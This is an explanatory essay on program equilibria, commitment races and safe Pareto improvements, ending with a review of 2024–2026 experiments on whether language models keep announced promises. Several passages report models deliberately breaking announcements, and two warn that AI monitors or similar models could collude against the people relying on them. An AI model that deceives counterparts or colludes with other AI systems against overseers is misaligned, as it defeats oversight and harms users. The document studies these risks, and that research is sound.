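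Standard theory can explain this cooperation. A player's choice of program affects what the other program does, so a follower of CDT who expects to meet the copy-only program will submit it too. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes this point against writers who thought such cooperation required a theory like FDT. The program is a commitment of the kind Schelling described, except that each player's commitment depends on the other's. Players can still do badly, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

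The copy-only program is also very fragile, because an extra space in one player's file makes both programs defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones to include.

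It seems more sensible to run the other program and see what it does. But if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever reaches a decision. (*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows for programs that never halt by assigning them a default act, such as defection.)

### Proofs and simulations

Barasz and colleagues avoid the endless loop by having programs look for proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a standard system of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

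The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, and each program seems to need a proof about the other before it can act. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles which outcome occurs. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does, and write □A for "there is a proof of A".

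1. The second program cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so □A implies B. In the same way, □B implies A.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each. So if there is a proof of "A and B", both statements are true.
3. The system of arithmetic can itself prove step 2, because this only requires reading the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P", it can prove P. It can therefore prove "A and B".

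Both programs find the proof and cooperate. There is no matching argument for mutual defection, because FairBot defects when it fails to find a proof of cooperation, without needing a proof of defection. The result also holds for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough. The two FairBots can have different authors and programming languages, and to some extent different systems of logic.

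FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. The added proof needs a slightly stronger system of logic than ordinary arithmetic, because FairBot defects against a constant defector when it finds no proof of cooperation, and ordinary arithmetic can't show that no such proof exists without assuming its own consistency.

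These proof searches can be extremely slow and are of little use against programs that are hard to analyse. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a simpler method. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against this same program and copies the opponent's simulated move.

When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, until one program cooperates without running a simulation. With ε at 5%, this takes about 20 steps on average. The program that simulated the last one copies its move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move.

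An opponent that cooperates with probability x will meet cooperation with probability 0.05 + 0.95x. With the payoffs above, its expected payoff is

$$1 + 2(0.05 + 0.95x) - x = 1.1 + 0.9x$$

which is highest, at 2, when it always cooperates. A constant defector gets 1.1, slightly more than it would get from FairBot. With three players, the method runs into trouble. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out, a program that simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε each starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. At 5% that is 1.9, and by the tenth round there would be more than 600 of them.

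Agents in the real world can seldom read each other completely. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give each program only probabilities about which program it is facing. Their model ranges from the ordinary game, where these probabilities carry no information about the opponent, to Tennenholtz's game, where they identify it exactly. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs spread through a population.

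Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a warning. Some proposals for controlling AI systems have one system check another and report misconduct. If each has an incentive to report the other but both do better when neither reports, "cooperation" in their dilemma means colluding against the people who rely on the reports. People who set up such checks may therefore want to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

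### Almost any bargain can be an equilibrium

Tennenholtz also proved a more general result. A player's *threat point* is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold her, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. If the players could reach an outcome by each choosing an act, possibly at random, and it gives everyone at least their threat point, then some program equilibrium produces it. Each player submits a program that checks whether all the submitted texts match. If they do, the program plays that player's part in the outcome. If one player's text differs, the other players' programs hold her to her threat point.

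Game theorists call results like this folk theorems. The original ones concern repeated games, in which players can punish a defector in later rounds, but here the punishment comes in the same round. In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a folk theorem for conditional commitments in general. Their theorem also covers outcomes that players reach by a joint lottery.

The theorem's equilibria include some very lopsided bargains. Suppose the first player's program defects 45% of the time if the second player's program always cooperates, and defects every time if it doesn't. If the second player accepts, the first averages 2.45 and the second 1.10. If the second player refuses, both defect and get 1. The second player does better by accepting, so this is an equilibrium, and so is the same bargain with the roles reversed.

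The hitchhiker story fixes the fare at $1,000, which hides the problem. Any fare between $100 and $1,000,000 would leave both the traveller and the driver better off than no rescue. If the traveller has visibly committed never to pay more than $101, a driver who considers only what is best for her from then on will still give him a lift. If the driver has visibly committed to leave behind anyone who won't pay $999,000, an uncommitted traveller will agree to pay it. If both have made these commitments, no fare is acceptable to both and she leaves him in the desert.

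DiGiovanni distinguishes two kinds of problem. In the first, the agents agree on which outcome is better and only need a way to reach it, and conditional commitments solve this well. In the second, the agents want different outcomes, though they all prefer any of these to no agreement. Being better at making commitments doesn't settle which outcome they should choose, and it lets each agent insist on its own favourite.

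### The commitment race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose acts only by their expected consequences and give no weight to how their options came about, as agents do under standard theory. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. Each therefore gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to.

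The usual illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other. The numbers here are illustrative.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| First driver goes straight | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver does best to go straight if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other goes straight. If one driver throws out his steering wheel in full view of the other, he can only go straight, so the other swerves and the first driver gets 5.

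Now suppose each driver has to decide whether to throw out his steering wheel before seeing what the other has done. Let q be the chance that the other driver throws his out. If neither does, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 3 to each on average.

$$EU(\text{commit}) = 5(1-q) - 10q = 5 - 15q$$

$$EU(\text{wait}) = 3(1-q) + q = 3 - 2q$$

Committing is better when q, the probability that the other driver commits, is below 2/13, or about 15%. If each driver thinks this probability is 10%, each expects a payoff of 3.5 from committing and 2.8 from waiting, so both throw out their steering wheels and they crash.

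If the drivers judge each other correctly, the result is less dramatic. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each commits with probability 2/13, they crash in 2.4% of their meetings, and each gets an average payoff of 2.69. They would average 3 if neither could remove the steering wheel. Being able to commit therefore leaves both worse off, although each would benefit from being the only one who could.

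Kokotajlo adds that committing first needn't mean committing earlier in time. An agent that works out that its opponent is certain to go straight will swerve, just as if it had seen the opponent throw out the steering wheel. Thinking carefully about an opponent can therefore leave an agent worse off, which gives it a reason to commit before thinking much. He compares this to the centipede game because the agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early.

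One objection is that damaging fights are fairly rare among people, so clever machines should be at least as good at avoiding them. Kokotajlo answers that people can't bind themselves for life on a whim, while an AI system might do so by altering its code. It might also be able to prove its commitment more easily, and be harmed less by retaliation or a bad reputation. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to commit to it.

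He calls his claims strong but weakly held, and says he isn't certain the problem is big. The example above also leaves its size unclear. A driver who thinks there is at least a one-in-six chance that the other has committed will wait, so knowing about the race discourages people from entering it. But two drivers who both know about it can still underestimate the chance that the other has committed.

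### A fair demand or a threat

An agent might try to stay out of the race to commit first by committing only to a fair share and resisting anyone who demands more. The agent must then distinguish fair demands from bullying, and Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that distinguish them differently.

Suppose two farmers have to divide 100 units of water, and neither gets any if they can't agree. The first can use all 100 units, the second can use only 50, and each unit is worth 1 to whoever uses it. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the division that maximizes the product of the two farmers' gains, which here is 50 units each (50 × 50 = 2,500). The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each farmer the same fraction of the most they could gain. The first could gain at most 100 and the second at most 50, so the first gets 66.7 units and the second 33.3, two-thirds of the maximum for each.

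Both solutions treat the farmers impartially, and economists have defended both. If the first farmer has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky share and the second to the Nash share, together they demand 116.7 units. Each regards the other as a bully, refuses to give way and gets nothing. In Kokotajlo's version, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies heavily. They meet many years later, find that they define bullying differently, and go to war.

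A more flexible policy is to demand a fair share and refuse unfair offers only some of the time, more often the more unfair they are. This can be worked out for Chicken. If you answer a committed driver by going straight with probability s, he can expect 5(1 − s) − 10s = 5 − 15s. That is less than the 3 he would get from a coin toss if s is above 2/15, so going straight slightly more than 13% of the time takes the profit out of committing. When you do meet such a driver, the policy costs you something, since your own expected payoff is about −0.5 and you could have had 1 by swerving. (Gauthier's test would reject this as a failed threat unless it belonged to a policy that paid overall.)

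The calculation assumes that the other driver knew your policy before he committed. DiGiovanni calls the general proposal the Fair Policy and argues that it solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it, or if others choose their policies in response to yours. He sees no strong reason to expect either. You refuse to adjust your demand to other people's because they could exploit you if you did, and they may refuse for the same reason. He also doesn't think capable agents will all reason alike about bargaining, because the best way to bargain depends on whom one meets, and agents with different histories will have met different opponents.

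### Whether updateless agents escape the race

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best before they observed anything, can end up in the same crash as agents that race to commit. An agent that lets its choice depend on what its opponent does can avoid a collision, but it also gives the opponent a way to control it. An updateless agent makes this trade-off using its original beliefs. If it started out thinking that most drivers swerve, it will adopt a policy of going straight whatever it sees, and two such agents will hit each other.

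DiGiovanni had made a similar argument the year before. When two updateless agents both refuse to let their demands depend on the other's, they are back to playing Chicken without seeing each other. The more each agent originally expected the other to swerve, the more reason it has to go straight, and their original expectations may not match.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Soto's description of updateless agents as afraid of information. In his view, an updateless agent can learn anything, because it responds to what it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the talk of fear was a caricature meant for lay readers. The trade-off he meant was about which information an agent lets its actions *depend* on. The agent makes that choice using its original beliefs, so agents that start with different beliefs may still choose policies that clash.

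Yudkowsky's clarification defends the theory against the charge that it recommends ignorance, but the drivers in the example above can still crash. Each may see the other's wheel come off and understand what will happen next. They keep going because, according to their original beliefs, drivers who keep going in that situation do better on average.

Soto also questions the suggestion that very intelligent agents would surely find a way to coordinate. He thinks it confuses tasks that get easier as a machine improves, such as beating a human at the board game Go, with tasks that don't, such as beating a copy of itself. Better reasoning gives agents more reliable ways to cooperate but also cleverer ways to obtain a larger share, and he has seen no convincing argument that the first effect will outweigh the second.

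Another reader proposed that agents should take account of everything they work out by thinking but remain updateless about what they observe. Such an agent would never lose by thinking longer, so it would have no reason to commit in a hurry. It would do worse in some unusual cases, such as when a predictor bases a bet like counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi instead of a coin toss, but the reader was willing to accept that loss. Soto replied that the rule works well if everyone follows it, but that an agent that commits before working out what its opponent will do could still exploit those who think first.

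In the discussion of DiGiovanni's article, a commenter called interstice argued that followers of CDT would commit in advance to behave like followers of a theory such as FDT, and so get the same benefits. DiGiovanni answered that such commitments help when other agents see them and respond. In a race, the agents commit without seeing each other, so they don't get this benefit, and following FDT doesn't provide it unless the two agents' reasoning is closely linked. Interstice also asked why people shouldn't leave these problems to future AI systems, which will know more. DiGiovanni replied that early systems might get into a race before they had thought about the subject, and that people might build bad commitments into them.

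### Revising commitments

*Open-minded updatelessness*, proposed on LessWrong in 2023, is meant to keep agents from being stuck with their initial ignorance. When an open-minded agent comes across an idea it had never considered, it works out what it would have wanted to commit to if it had known about that idea from the beginning, and does that. It still ignores information that would only weaken its bargaining position, such as the news that its opponent has demanded a large share.

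This could help the farmers. If the first farmer chose the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution without having heard of any other, he can reconsider when he learns about Nash's, and may conclude that he should have been willing to accept either. DiGiovanni agrees that it prevents commitments made out of this kind of ignorance, if the agent can actually choose this way when the time comes and can convince others that it will. But the drivers in Chicken already understand the game completely, and each commits because he thinks the other probably won't.

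Agents could also make commitments that lapse when they clash. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Verification takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if it discovers that the other has made an incompatible one. But an opponent who knows about this condition can make a high demand and wait for the other side to back down.

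Yudkowsky has suggested a procedure for agents with different ideas of fairness. Each time an agent turns down a proposal, it makes a new one that is worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. If the ideal outcome is 100 for each, an agent might next offer to take 98 and leave the other 99, then to take 96 and leave 98. Two agents who do this will usually agree on an outcome that wastes a little but is far better than a fight, and neither gains by starting from a greedier idea of fairness.

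DiGiovanni likes these properties but doubts that everyone would take part. One agent may be confident that the other would give in without the procedure. It may also fear that the other will demand more once a fight is no longer likely. The other could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded in a situation that never arose, which is harder than proving what its program does now.

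### Making conflict cheaper without changing the demands

A *safe Pareto improvement* leaves open who should get what. It is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. If **p** is the list of programs the agents would have used, **f** is the change and uᵢ is agent i's payoff, then

$$u_i(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{p})) \ge u_i(\mathbf{p})$$

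for every agent i and every **p** in the range under consideration. The usual approach is to make failed bargaining less destructive while everyone goes on bargaining as if it were still just as destructive.

One version uses a *surrogate goal*. Suppose a blackmailer can spend 10 to do 100 of damage to a company. The company has an agent negotiate for it. The agent also dislikes the deletion of a certain worthless file, and it gives in to threats against the file exactly as often as it would to threats against the company. If deleting the file costs the blackmailer only 9, he will threaten the file. He gets paid as often as before, and when he isn't paid, he deletes the file instead of damaging the company. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, and Oesterheld later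 developed the more general theory.

Another version adds a renegotiation clause. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two agents are negotiating over which values to give a powerful AI system. One demands a 50% share for its values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get that. With the clause, each still makes the same demand. If the demands clash and both programs contain the clause, the agents still fight for control, but without the device. They don't have to agree on what is fair, only that a fight is better without the device.

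Ensuring that the demands stay the same is harder. Suppose the drivers in Chicken put up barriers that raise the payoff from a crash from −10 to 0. If they commit as often as before, with probability 2/13, their average payoff rises from 2.69 to 2.93. But if the other driver commits with probability q, committing now yields 5 − 5q and swerving yields 3 − 2q, so committing is better whenever q is below 2/3. In the new symmetric equilibrium, each driver commits two-thirds of the time, they crash in 44% of their meetings, and each averages 1.67, which is less than the 2.69 they averaged without the barriers.

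DiGiovanni discusses two conditions meant to rule out this kind of response. Under *participation independence*, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side hadn't joined the arrangement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join. The drivers meet the first condition, because each decides about his wheel without seeing whether the other has agreed to the barriers. But they fail the second, since they commit more often only because they expect the barriers to be there. DiGiovanni leaves open whether agents need to insist on the second condition. The example suggests they should, at least when they can foresee the arrangement before settling on their demands.

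Even if an arrangement would benefit everyone, an agent may have reasons not to join it. The other side might bargain harder because the agent has joined, or might stay out and bargain harder against those who do join. The agents may also prefer different arrangements, which brings back the original bargaining problem on a smaller scale. In 2024 DiGiovanni and his colleagues found conditions under which every agent would choose to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had fully given in to the others. Those results assume that the agents commit simultaneously, have certain beliefs about those who stay out, and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs.

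The agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, aims to relax these assumptions and prevent people from ruling out such arrangements by accident. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a conflict broke out when nobody was available to approve a change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. Few people work on any of this. The center's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals* puts the total at about two and a half full-time positions.

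### What a designer has to decide

Anyone who builds an agent that can bind itself has to decide what it should commit to. A commitment to demand a fixed share is easy for others to verify, but it will conflict with any demand for more than what is left. A conditional rule like FairBot's allows strangers to cooperate, but it doesn't determine how to divide the gains when several divisions are possible. Renegotiation clauses require the least agreement, since both sides can accept them while still disagreeing about everything else.

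DiGiovanni suggests agents should adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments. Whoever then sets the demands will care about the threats those demands provoke. An agent that fixes its demands first, knowing that future threats will be aimed at something harmless, has less reason to moderate them. This favours committing early to ways of limiting the damage from a conflict, and later to how much to ask for.

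The agent will also need some knowledge before it commits, and some kinds are safer to gather than others. Suppose a driver in the original game thinks the proportion of drivers who commit is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. If he has to decide without knowing which, he should go by the average of 20% and wait, which is worth 2.6. If he first finds out the true proportion, he can commit when it is 10% and wait when it is 30%, which is worth 2.95 on average. No single opponent can exploit him for knowing how drivers behave in general, but an opponent could exploit him if he watched that opponent and always chose the best response. Soto thinks agents may find many kinds of knowledge that are safe to gather, but doubts that any simple rule will identify them all.

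Finally, the designer has to decide when the agent may reconsider. If the hitchhiker can reconsider whenever paying no longer benefits him, the driver will leave him in the desert. If he can never reconsider, he will also pay a driver who turns out to have sabotaged his car to sell him a lift, and drivers who know this will have a reason to sabotage cars. A better policy is to pay rescuers and refuse saboteurs, but he has to think of saboteurs and adopt the policy before he needs the lift. An open-minded agent could add the exception later, when it first learned that such drivers exist, but the driver would then have to trust the agent to tell a real discovery from a convenient excuse.

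## Promises made by language models, 2024–2026

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous amounts of text and then adjust them to be useful. How the models make decisions is a by-product of that training, and nobody chose a decision theory for them. They increasingly act on people's behalf, sometimes in dealings with other models, so researchers have begun to test what they do when keeping a promise would leave them worse off.

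### Announcements the models did not choose

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six one-shot games for three to five players. Every player announces a choice in public and then makes the real choice in private, with no penalty if the two differ. Only one model took part at a time. The prompt listed the announcements by the model and the other players, and included the instruction "Your goal is to maximize your final payout."

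In one game, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. With three players, each token a player contributes returns only half a token to that player, so giving nothing is the dominant option. When OpenAI's GPT-5 announced a contribution above zero, it almost always gave less than it had announced. Qwen3-30B, a smaller model from Alibaba, always gave exactly what it had announced.

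Across all six games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The design makes a high rate likely, because three of the games have two options, three have six, and every possible announcement comes up equally often. A player that ignored its announcement would depart from it half the time in the two-option games and five times in six in the six-option games. That averages 66.7%, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. Most of the other models had lower rates, so their announcements did have some influence on them.

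This influence may have had a cause other than honesty. In a game called Weakest Link, the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. In about 80% of its decisions in this game, Qwen3-30B did what it had announced although another choice would have increased its own reward without harming the group. It may have failed to find the better choice.

Shi and colleagues call every departure from an announced action a lie, but they sort the lies into four classes by the effects each would have if the other players did as they announced.

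| Class | Model's own payoff | Group's welfare | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Does not fall | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | Does not rise | 19.3% |

For example, three players fish in a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish in total, leaving everyone with nothing. The model has announced that it will take two, and the others have announced four each. Taking only one would be a win-win lie, because it saves the lake and the model still gets a fish. Taking none would be an altruistic lie, because it saves the lake for the others and the model gains nothing. It seems harsh to call either a broken promise, since no one would want the model to take the second fish.

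GPT-5.1 then rated the explanations that the models gave for 20,428 departures. About half never mentioned the model's announcement, with the proportion ranging from 19% for one of Alibaba's larger models to 83% for GPT-5-mini. Shi and colleagues conclude that models usually maximize their payoff without reflecting on the promise. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and some companies filter the reasoning that their models show, so not mentioning the promise is weak evidence that a model overlooked it. Some explanations addressed the promise explicitly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic, announced that it would take no fish, took five, and gave a reason that Hobbes's Foole could have given: "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

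The main weakness of the experiment is that the experimenters assigned the announcements, so that every model would face the same opportunities, instead of letting the models make their own. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned announcements would probably break their own as well. Vanberg's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because his students kept their own promises more often than promises somebody else had made. The models were also told to maximize the payout, so keeping an announcement that lowered it would have meant disobeying instructions.

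### Announcements of their own

In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models decide what to announce. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action in private. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated its trust in each of the others. The next round's planning prompt included these ratings. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

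The table gives the percentage of agents that broke their announcements in four of the games, when all five agents in a group ran on the same model.

| Game | Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Average payoff in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | GPT | 90 | 97 | 100 | 92 | 2.00 |
| | Claude | 100 | 6 | 22 | 21 | 2.00 |
| | Llama | 96 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 3.00 |
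| Public Goods | GPT | 97 | 62 | 11 | 5 | 5.03 |
| | Claude | 100 | 17 | 6 | 8 | 6.07 |
| | Llama | 89 | 87 | 87 | 90 | 5.21 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | GPT | 10 | 19 | 36 | 33 | −1.53 |
| | Claude | 60 | 68 | 63 | 58 | −1.45 |
| | Llama | 98 | 41 | 59 | 70 | 0.20 |
| Weakest Link | GPT | 57 | 19 | 15 | 11 | 0.64 |
| | Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| | Llama | 72 | 52 | 12 | 10 | 2.65 |

How often each model broke its announcements depended on the game, so none of them is simply honest or dishonest. Claude broke none of its announcements in Weakest Link but 62% of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama broke an average of 10% in the fishing game and 99% in a game about whether to go to a bar that might be crowded.

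An agent that often breaks its announcements isn't always a bad partner. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Choosing the expensive dish gains a diner 5 and adds only 1.2 to their share of the bill, so it is the dominant option. But if everyone orders it, each diner nets 2, and if everyone orders the cheap dish, each nets 3. GPT agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one, and earned more. Claude agents started out like GPT agents, but from the second round most of them honestly announced that they would order the expensive dish, though they were no more cooperative than before.

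In Public Goods, the risk of losing others' trust may have had some effect. GPT and Claude agents broke nearly all their announcements in the first round but few by the tenth. Claude agents also began to contribute more, and their payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.50. GPT agents ended up earning 5.03, about what they would have earned if nobody had contributed.

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses 5 unless somebody volunteers. If someone does, volunteers get 0 and the rest get 1. In the first round, 98% of Llama agents and 60% of Claude agents announced that they would volunteer, but none of them did in any of the 40 groups. Each apparently left it to the others. An agent that doubted the others' offers would have had good reason to volunteer as it had announced, to avoid losing 5.

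Agents' private plans suggest that they often broke their announcements deliberately. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT and Llama agents that broke their announcements had almost always planned to announce one dish and order the other. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT agents had planned to break only 4.5% of the announcements they broke. The plans are imperfect evidence of intent because the planning prompt has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will announce, which suggests that the two might differ, and the final prompt reminds the agent of its plan.

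Agents that relied on others' announcements could do badly in groups of mixed models. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round, while they earned 2.62 each. When the Claude agents announced the cheap dish, the Llama agent tended to order it, but they didn't. In groups with two Llama agents and three GPT agents, however, the Llama agents earned 4.38 and the GPT agents only 1.53. When a Claude agent joined four GPT agents, all five soon began to announce truthfully that they would defect by ordering the expensive dish. They came to trust one another to do what they said, and their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, although they still earned only 2 each.

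### Messages and contracts

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models stories with more realistic decisions, such as whether a country should accept limits on autonomous weapons. Each of the 1,535 stories is structured as one of six two-player games, and the same model usually plays both sides. The models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of cases overall and in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. When the experimenters removed the stories and left only the payoffs, about 91% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas ended in mutual defection. Shi and colleagues also used bare games with explicit payoffs, so their results may overstate how readily models would break a promise in a more natural setting.

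Cobben and colleagues then described arrangements in the prompt that might help. In one version the players exchanged non-binding messages, and in another they signed a binding contract. Across six models and all the games, every arrangement raised the share of best joint outcomes above the initial 62%. Contracts added only 3 percentage points, while a mediator who privately recommended a choice to each player added 31.

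In Chicken, where two drivers head straight at each other, messages raised the crash rate from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%. The prompt told the models that the other driver would swerve, and they often responded by going straight. This is the best reply to someone who will swerve, but both drivers had received the same assurance and reasoned the same way. A contract that bound the other driver to swerve would have ruled out a crash, so the experiment tests how models respond to hearing about a commitment rather than how they behave under an enforced one.

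Schelling's analysis of commitment predicts part of this result. In Chicken, a driver who promises to swerve removes the other driver's reason to swerve, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma people hope that a promise to cooperate will encourage the other side to do the same. The drivers could have avoided the crash if each had noticed that the other was likely to reason the same way.

### Newcomb-like questions and similar partners

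Newcomb's problem also raises the question of how far an agent should treat another's reasoning as a guide to its own choice. Oesterheld and colleagues began the systematic testing of language models on this subject in 2024 with a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) credits them with first finding that more capable models tend to view evidential decision theory (EDT) more favourably. Anthropic later found the same tendency when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

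These findings are about models' answers to questions, and models may act differently. Even a model that acted on EDT wouldn't necessarily keep its promises. EDT favours cooperating with a twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it gives the rescued hitchhiker no reason to pay.

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in this kind of situation. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, as a score from 0% to 100%, at first without explaining how it was measured. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it included a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

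A simple calculation shows why a high score might matter. Suppose that two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Let b be the probability that the other player will make the same choice as you because it reasons as you do, and suppose that it otherwise defects. Then

$$EU(\text{cooperate}) = 2b$$

$$EU(\text{defect}) = 1$$

and cooperating is better when b is above one half. If the other player instead does the *opposite* of what you do whenever it doesn't match you, defecting is worth b + 3(1 − b), and cooperating is better only when b is above three-quarters. The models' explanations contained both assumptions, but the first was more common. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) would ignore both calculations and defect.

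Kundu and colleagues use this idea to define a new kind of equilibrium. A shared strategy is in equilibrium if no player would gain by switching, given that each expects the others to switch too with probability b. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0, while at b = 1 the players have to choose whichever shared strategy is best for all of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, full cooperation is the only equilibrium once b is above one half.

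The explanations suggest that the models cooperated mainly for their own benefit. They regularly mentioned maximizing the model's own payoff and hardly ever mentioned the welfare of both players. As the score rose, more explanations included the argument that similar reasoners would reach the same conclusion. GPT-5.4 mini often treated the other player as a separate decision-maker, as a follower of CDT would, and it defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior is harder to explain, because it cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%.

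The source of the score had much less effect on the models. In later tests, Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from a particular set of questions, for example about science, morality or personality, and this made little difference to how often they cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku even responded to scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. The open models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly treated such scores as meaningless, but when the score was 100%, one still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%.

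Agreement about coin tosses is not evidence that two agents will make the same decision, so no form of EDT or functional decision theory (FDT) recommends cooperating because of it. A model may therefore explain the theory correctly and still apply it where it doesn't hold. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar, which suggests they were responding partly to the wording. Kundu and colleagues cite more encouraging work by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), who found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason as it did, not on whether both players were the same model.

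### From conduct to design

These experiments are good evidence that a model's promise alone is a poor guide to what it will do. The same model can keep a promise in one game and break one in another, and its behavior can change with the payoffs, the wording and the other players. Results for a particular model also go out of date quickly. Companies had withdrawn two of the models in GT-HarmBench before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests.

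It is harder to infer a decision procedure from this conduct. A model that breaks a promise might be following standard theory, or it might be obeying an instruction to maximize its payout, misreading the game or ignoring the announcement. A model that cooperates with a similar partner might be reasoning as EDT recommends or just responding to friendly language. The experiments on people had the same difficulty.

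Even if researchers knew how each model decides, a designer would still need to know how other agents respond to a model that keeps its promises. In the one-shot games of Shi and colleagues, the other players' announcements were fixed lines in a prompt, so they could not reward a model for being trustworthy. The repeated games let other players respond, but GPT, Claude and Llama differ in many ways besides how they treat promises. To isolate the effect of keeping promises, an experimenter would have to train versions of one model that differ only in this respect, let other agents detect the difference with varying accuracy, and compare how well each version does.

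Kundu and colleagues come closest to letting one model detect how another decides. In some of their tests, a model read another's answers and explanations on a set of questions, rated how similar the two were, and was later given that rating before playing. The models rated one another as highly similar even on a very hard set of academic questions, where their answers often disagreed. Cooperating on the basis of such ratings is dangerous. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, defects whatever the score, so a partner that judged it similar enough to trust would usually get nothing. In Gauthier's terms, such a partner trusts too many straightforward maximizers for constraint to be worthwhile. In GT-HarmBench, different models playing each other reach the best joint outcome less often than when each plays itself, and the most cooperative models bear most of the loss.

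A designer also has to decide whose interests count. A user who asks a model to get the best price may not want it to honour a careless offer, though the seller would. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might use their similarity to collude against users or other people. A model that broke such an agreement would be doing what its user would want. They also say they are unlikely to settle whether an ideally rational agent should reason as their equilibrium requires, and they offer the equilibrium as a description of how models behave.
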